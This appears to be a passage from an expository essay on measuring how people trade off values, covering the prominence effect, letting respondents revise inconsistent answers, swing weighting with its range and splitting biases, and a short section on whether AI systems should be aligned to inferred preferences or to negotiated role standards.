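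The rule also accepts any distortion present in every observed situation. Suppose a customer sees the French wine only in the shop, where it now costs $18 and the Australian wine costs $10. With the salience weights from the earlier example, she always buys the Australian wine, so the rule ranks it higher, even though the French wine is worth $2 more to her with undistorted weights. For this sort of reason, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have argued that an analyst needs a model of how people decide before judging what is good for them. Using such a model improves on the rule only if the model is correct.

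### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think purification rests on a mistaken picture of people, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, yet he may find no reason that settles which matters more. If so, he makes no mistake by taking the one at the front. Removing every error from Joe's reasoning would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

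The argument is persuasive when the options are close and their attributes are very different. It does not show that such cases are common, and it does not apply to obvious errors such as paying more for the same energy.

Hausman replied that a purified preference need not exist inside anyone's head. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that he describes it as an account of what matters most to someone, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* also defends purification without an inner agent, by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. That requirement explains why $60 and $120 cannot both guide the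 decision about the office, but not which one she should give up.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to give a single address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. An employer who has to compensate workers for longer commutes could likewise settle on $90 a minute, as long as he presents it as a convention. Calling the rate a convention seems the most honest way to describe many single exchange rates. Sugden would go further and judge policies by the opportunities they give people. On his view, nobody would need to know the worker's rate if she could accept or refuse the move.

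### Prominence and moral priority

People who choose by the more important attribute may be making an error or acting on a principle. Slovic came to think that the prominence effect often leads people to choose against values they sincerely profess. *The Prominence Effect*, on the Arithmetic of Compassion website, applies his argument to American foreign policy. US leaders call preventing genocide a core national interest, but the government has usually stayed out when intervention seemed to conflict with security. By the website's count, about 480,000 people died in Sudan and more than 470,000 in Syria. On this account, officials choose security because it is the easiest reason to defend, and they never work out how much security they are getting in exchange for so many lives.

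According to the website, these deliberations are secret, so we cannot tell how officials weighed the options. They may have doubted that intervention would save lives, or cared less about foreign lives than they said. The case illustrates how prominence could override a professed value, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

Prominence also has a more favourable interpretation. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term protected values in 1997 for values that people refuse to trade against others, especially money. Someone who holds human life as a protected value chooses the safer road programme because she thinks lives come first. A matching task requires her to put a price on lives, which she considers wrong, so her choice is the better guide to her values. Some of the Swedish respondents whose matching answers were unusable may have held such a value.

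Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo tradeoff" for an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. In one of his experiments, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought less of the administrator if he deliberated long, even when he saved the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. People therefore have a social reason to decide taboo tradeoffs quickly by the prominent attribute, and their choices may partly reflect how they want others to see them.

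Few people apply a protected value without exception. Someone who gave safety absolute priority would never drive to a restaurant. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in later experiments that many people softened their absolute statements after thinking about counterexamples.

Putting lives first can be a reason to reject the safer option. In the traffic problem, programme X saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, but spending that money on road barriers at $0.5 million per life would save 86. A respondent who picks X because lives come first is therefore mistaken by her own standard if the government would otherwise build the barriers, though X may be the right choice by that standard if it would otherwise cut taxes. An analyst can tell respondents what else the money would buy and see whether they switch. Those who switch to save more lives were already putting lives first, but had not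 worked out which choice would do that.

### Letting people revise their choices

Researchers can show people where their answers conflict and let them decide which, if any, were mistakes. Benjamin and colleagues did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students faced the same decision in several forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. The researchers then used a computer to show them pairs of conflicting answers and ask whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. Students could change either answer, both or neither. If they had chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, they could also rank the three options. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

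| Among the 237 who returned | Initial choices | After all revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies between forms, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular choices, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Students may have changed their answers to please the researchers. As a check, the computer also prompted them to reconsider some pairs of answers that were already consistent. They changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. So they did not change their answers whenever they were asked to reconsider, but they may still have wanted to look consistent, which would also lead them to leave consistent pairs alone.

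Better evidence comes from a kind of inconsistency that did not decline. Even after repeated chances to revise, some students chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed events that could have happened earlier but had not. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they would presumably have removed this inconsistency too, so missed opportunities may really matter to them.

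Benjamin and colleagues estimate that revision cut random variation in choices by 70%. They found no systematic change in average risk aversion, although those estimates were imprecise. An analyst may therefore learn more about individuals from revised choices, without much change in the average tradeoff.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck instead began by asking participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider where their choices broke a rule they had selected. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. Because participants had endorsed the rule beforehand, it is harder to object that the researchers imposed it. But neither experiment asked people to reconcile a choice with a matching answer.

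Revising an answer may reveal what someone valued all along or create a new value. The statistician Leonard Savage, for example, preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own axioms of rational choice rule out holding both preferences. He then noticed that both problems could be reduced to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

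Infante and colleagues doubt that he discovered anything. He had two conflicting preferences, added a third, and used it to choose between them. They see no reason to think that this reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer.

An experiment could test this for the commuting example. When respondents reconsider, a random half would start from their matching answers and the other half from their choices. If both groups settled near $80 a minute, that would suggest a value that does not depend on the starting point. If one group settled near $60 and the other near $120, the procedure would have created much of the agreement within each person's answers. Agreement between the groups would not prove that such a value exists, because something common to both versions of the procedure could have pushed everyone towards $80.

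A value that someone forms while revising her answers can still have authority. She has seen both answers, considered what each implies and accepted one, which she had not done when she first gave them. It therefore seems reasonable to prefer revised answers when deciding on her behalf, provided that she was free to leave the conflict unresolved. If she left it unresolved, the analyst should report the range her answers span.

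### Preferences as a target for AI

Methods that train AI systems on human choices usually treat the inferred preferences as the goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning and training on human votes both assume that a single objective can represent people's preferences and that its authority does not change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target because people derive them from more basic values and reasons.

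They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each of her values, then tries to make the values comparable, and then acts. An exchange rate between values can arise only in the second stage, and it may depend on the situation or not arise at all. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent, because if she were indifferent, an extra $100 in one country would decide her choice. A reward function gives each option a single number, so it can only represent her as preferring one option or being exactly indifferent.

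Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They object to using a reward function as the goal of an assistant that helps someone for years, because her preferences will change and may have adapted to bad circumstances or been influenced by the assistant. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to her and refuse to harm others. In their view, annotators already apply such standards when they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they would personally like.

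Other writers accept part of this. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows the standards of a role to override preferences in some circumstances.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but object that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. They would train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to reflect people's differing values only inside those limits. Part of their case is that people say they want accurate answers but reward flattering ones. Siding with accuracy requires them to give people's considered statements more authority than their votes, which may well be right but is itself a decision about which preferences count.

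The tradeoffs also remain when standards replace preferences. A standard of helpfulness does not determine how much accuracy an answer may lose to be half as long. Annotators who apply the standard can overlook errors and reward length, just as they can when reporting preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want to use human judgements as data, and Kazeev and Phan leave many value tradeoffs to the people concerned. Both proposals therefore need exchange rates between values, although neither would treat them as final.

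An assistant that followed Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards could tell the worker that her answers imply the shorter commute is worth between $2,400 and $4,800 a year to her, explain where the two figures come from, and let her decide about the $3,200. A system that sorts thousands of job listings for her cannot ask about each one, so it needs a rate, and its developers will have to choose one unless she sets it herself.

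## A worked elicitation and its checks

In an invented case, a city plans to cut smog, and an analyst wants to know how much extra tax a resident would pay each year for every smoggy day avoided. He starts with a matching task, in which the resident names the tax rise that would make a programme that avoids 10 smoggy days a year exactly as good as no programme. She says $300, or $30 a day. He then asks whether she would accept the same programme at various prices. She accepts it at $550 and rejects it at $650, so her choices switch at about $60 a day. The prominence effect would produce a gap in this direction if clean air matters more to her than money.

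### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, a third method, people compare improvements across the whole range of each attribute. The resident first imagines the worst outcome on both attributes, with no smoggy days avoided and a tax rise of $1,000. She can improve one attribute to its best level, by either avoiding 20 smoggy days or cancelling the tax rise, and she chooses to avoid the smoggy days. The analyst gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points. She considers the other swing two thirds as valuable, so it gets 67 points. Rescaled to add up to 100, the swing weights are 60 for smog and 40 for tax.

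To find the weight of a single day or dollar, the analyst divides each swing weight by the size of its range:

exchange rate = (60 / 20 days) ÷ (40 / $1,000) = 3 ÷ 0.04 = $75 a day

Swing weights do not always give the highest rate. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that trade-off judgements, a form of matching, gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weights did. If smog is the more important attribute for this resident, her answers show the opposite pattern.

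The $75 may also be too low. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) argue in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* that people who start from 100 points for the most important attribute don't lower the points enough for the others. If the resident should have given the tax swing 50 points instead of 67, her rate would be $100. But Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that in almost all real decisions nobody knows the true weights.

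### When the range changes

Suppose the city discovers that it could avoid up to 40 smoggy days. If the resident values every day equally, the smog swing is now worth twice as much to her as before, while the value of the tax swing is unchanged. The ratio of the weights should rise from 60:40 to 120:40, or 75 and 25 after rescaling. If she repeats 60 and 40, her exchange rate falls to $37.50, although her views about smog and money have not changed.

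Experiments suggest that her answer would fall in between. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little, both when the researchers estimated weights by regression and when they asked for ratios of importance directly. The bias was smaller with regression. They measured the adjustment with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if a person leaves the ratio of weights unchanged and 1 if she adjusts it fully. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, von Nitzsch and Weber's values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In Fischer's experiments, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off judgements.

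The table applies some of these figures to the resident after the range doubles.

| Range sensitivity index | Smog weight | Tax weight | Implied rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 60 | 40 | $37.50 |
| 0.12 (Fischer, direct ratings) | 63 | 37 | $42 |
| 0.34 (von Nitzsch and Weber, mean) | 67 | 33 | $50 |
| 0.62 (Fischer, swing weights) | 71 | 29 | $61 |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 75 | 25 | $75 |

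A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, likewise found that swing and trade-off weights responded to ranges more than direct ratings did. Swing weighting therefore reduces the problem, but an estimate based on it could still be $14 a day too low.

One explanation is that people express a general attitude when they say how important something is. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) ran two early experiments, described in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*. By Monat's account, they found almost no sensitivity to range and concluded that people have a notion of importance that is independent of the decision at hand. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no sensitivity. The sixth used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, so participants had little except the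 range to guide them.

Ignoring ranges can produce strange results. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions a study of wind farms in which public acceptance varied by one point on a ten-point scale and investment costs varied by €117 million. One stakeholder gave acceptance seven times the weight of cost. Taken literally, those weights imply that one point of acceptance is worth €819 million.

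Monat's method keeps people's fixed importance weights but sets the ends of each scale at levels they consider terrible and excellent, whatever options are on offer. In one experiment, 42 students and staff evaluated three cars costing between $22,900 and $23,100. Swing weights led 14% of them to rank the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more and had slightly better mileage and style, while Monat's method led none of them to do so. Monat treats those rankings as errors, though a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the $100. The weights are better evidence of error. The median swing weight for price was 33% where the two methods disagreed, compared with 11% where they agreed, even though the prices differed by only $200.

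But in Monat's method, the exchange rate depends on where people set the ends of the scale. Suppose the resident gives avoided days a weight of 60 and tax a weight of 40, and she considers 20 avoided days excellent. Her rate is $75 per avoided day if a tax rise of $1,000 seems terrible to her, and $150 if only a rise of $2,000 does. In the car experiment, the price people considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Changing the scales while holding the weights constant can change which option comes first, as *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out.

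### When an attribute is split

The analyst could present smog as one attribute or split it into its effects on breathing and on visibility. Its total weight should be the same either way. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports a study in which people weighted three objectives, which the researchers described with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This splitting effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

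Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest instead that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the right weights for the resident are 60 for smog and 40 for tax, but she moves only halfway towards them. With smog as one attribute, she starts from 50 and 50 and reports 55 and 45, which implies $61 a day. With smog split in two, she starts from 33 for each of the three attributes and reports a total of 63 for smog and 37 for tax, which implies $86 a day.

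Later tests confirm that splitting an attribute affects weights, but not always in the same direction. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments on splitting, all of which found a difference in weights. One of them, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), involved local residents and students in a real decision about a lake and river. Marttunen and colleagues report that the effect has appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it. However, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) also warns that averages over large groups drift towards equal weights and do not describe what individuals do.

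Detail can have the opposite effect if people first divide the weight among broad objectives and then divide each objective's share among its parts. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, nearly all of which seem to have used this approach. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they could compare, attributes in the smallest group received more weight on average than those in the largest.

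For example, suppose the survey also covers noise, water quality and parks, and the resident always gives equal weights. If she weights all five attributes at once, smog and tax get 20 each, and avoiding a smoggy day is worth $50. If she first divides the weight between the environment and tax, smog gets 12.5 and tax gets 50, so avoiding a smoggy day is worth $12.50. Few people weight everything equally. In the real decisions, the lowest and highest weights for broad objectives averaged 15% and 43%. Still, the analyst should try more than one way of grouping the attributes before trusting the weights.

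### Checking the answers

The checks below are ordered from simplest to most demanding. A difference between the results of two methods means little if the resident's answers within one of them contradict each other.

The analyst begins with a pair that includes a dominated option. One programme avoids 10 smoggy days for $300 a year, and the other avoids 8 days for $400. If the resident chooses the second, she may have misread the question or assumed that a more expensive programme must have other benefits. He asks for her reason, clears up any misunderstanding and tries a new pair. If she chooses the dominated option again, he leaves her answers out of the estimate and reports the exclusion. If many residents fail this check, he should rewrite the question.

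He then repeats an earlier question after asking others, with the options in a different order. If she accepted 10 days for $550 and now rejects it, the reversal is a minor concern because $55 a day is close to her switching point. A reversal at $100 or $1,500 for the 10 days would be more serious. In either case, he asks more questions on both sides of $60 a day and fits a logit model. If she accepts three times in four at $50 a day and one time in four at $70, the estimate is still $60, but it is less precise than a clean switch would suggest. If the price hardly affects her answers, he cannot infer a rate from them.

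Questions can also be repeated after a much longer time. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeatedly elicited weights from stakeholders in a Swiss decision about water infrastructure. But after a long interval, a different answer may reflect a real change of mind.

The resident's answers have already failed the third check, which uses a second response form, because matching gave $30 per smoggy day avoided and choice gave $60. The analyst first checks whether the units contributed to the gap. She gave her matching answer in dollars, so he asks how many smoggy days a $300 programme would have to avoid to be just worth having. An answer of 10 would confirm the $30. An answer of 6 would imply $50 and suggest that responding in dollars had made tax count for more.

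With three or more attributes, he must also decide which one to trade the others against. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) found that this decision significantly affected the weights of 336 participants who considered which apartment to choose. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias.

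If the gap remains, the analyst shows her the conflict and lets her revise her answers. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested this step in an online survey of 769 Swiss residents about wastewater. Some participants saw where their swing and trade-off weights disagreed and could reconsider. They did better on a test of facts about the subject but found the process demanding. Their better factual knowledge is a reason to take their revised answers seriously, but it doesn't show that the new weights were more accurate. If the resident leaves her answers as they are, the analyst keeps both rates.

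To check the effect of changing the range, he repeats the swing questions with up to 40 smoggy days avoided. Weights that stay close to 60 and 40 suggest that she has ignored the change, but they could also be reasonable, for example if the programme would tackle the worst 20 days first and she hardly notices the others. He therefore asks what she would pay to go from 20 avoided days to 40. If she would pay nothing, her weights were right for both ranges. If she would pay as much as for the first 20, she has failed to adjust, so he restates the ranges and asks again. If that does not help, he sets the swing weights aside and relies on questions about specific programmes.

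He should also test whether a wider range changes her choices. Under relative thinking, a day counts for less when the options differ by more days, so her choices could shift in the same direction as unadjusted swing weights. If she still switches at $60 when the list includes much larger programmes, the weighting question is probably at fault.

The analyst next tests the effect of adding a third option. A large programme avoids 16 days for $900, and a small one avoids 6 days for $300, so the large one costs $60 for each additional day. He varies the large programme's price to find where she switches, once with a decoy that avoids 15 days at a higher price than the large programme, and once with a decoy that avoids 5 days for $350. The attraction effect would raise her switching point in the first case and lower it in the second. An effect as large as the one Somerville measured would move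 the rate from $60 to about $70. If the two switching points differ by more than her repeated answers do, he should go back to offering two programmes at a time, unless she will face the same three programmes in a real vote.

The last check is to predict choices that he held out when he estimated the rates. Suppose she accepts programmes costing $20, $40 and $50 a day in these choices and rejects those costing $70 and $90. A rate of $60 predicts all five answers, $75 gets one wrong and $30 gets two wrong. This is a good reason to use $60 to predict her vote, but it does not make $60 her true value, since the test itself consists of choices.

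If even the $60 rate predicts her choices badly, the check fails and the analyst looks for a pattern in the errors. If the rate predicts well for programmes that avoid 5 days but not for those that avoid 30, he can let the value of a day depend on how many the programme has already avoided, and test the new model on fresh choices. If he finds no pattern, he should not report a single rate from her choices.

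### Reporting a range

The analyst can report that avoiding a smoggy day is worth between $30 and $75 to the resident. Matching gives $30, choices give $60, and swing weights over a range of 20 days give $75. Using only the average, $55, the analyst would approve a programme that costs $50 per smoggy day avoided, and readers would not see that it fails at the matching rate. Testing each programme against all three rates is more informative. The table gives the resident's yearly net benefit from programmes that avoid 10 smoggy days.

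| Cost per day avoided | Matching ($30) | Choices ($60) | Swing weights ($75) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | +$100 | +$400 | +$550 | Passes under every method |
| $50 | −$200 | +$100 | +$250 | Depends on the method |
| $90 | −$600 | −$300 | −$150 | Fails under every method |

As with the office move, the analyst can recommend the first programme for this resident and advise against the third without settling which method is right. Both recommendations would still hold if the range check failed, because the $37.50 implied by unadjusted swing weights lies within the range. A failed check would be more likely to overturn a recommendation for a programme costing $70 a day, since only the swing weights over 20 days support it.

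The range from $30 to $75 is not a confidence interval, so more answers of the same kinds would not reduce it to a single value. Her value could also lie outside the range. If she did not know that smog worsens her son's asthma, all three rates may be too low.

For the $50 programme, the city could try to bring the cost below $30 a day, or let the resident decide. If officials have to adopt one rate, they should say which method it came from and why they chose that method.

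With a larger sample, the analyst should test the programme against each resident's own rates before adding up the results. Suppose the $50 programme passes under every method for 450 of 1,000 residents, fails under every method for 250, and passes under some methods but not others for the remaining 300. Support could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so whether the programme has a majority depends on which elicitation method the city uses.
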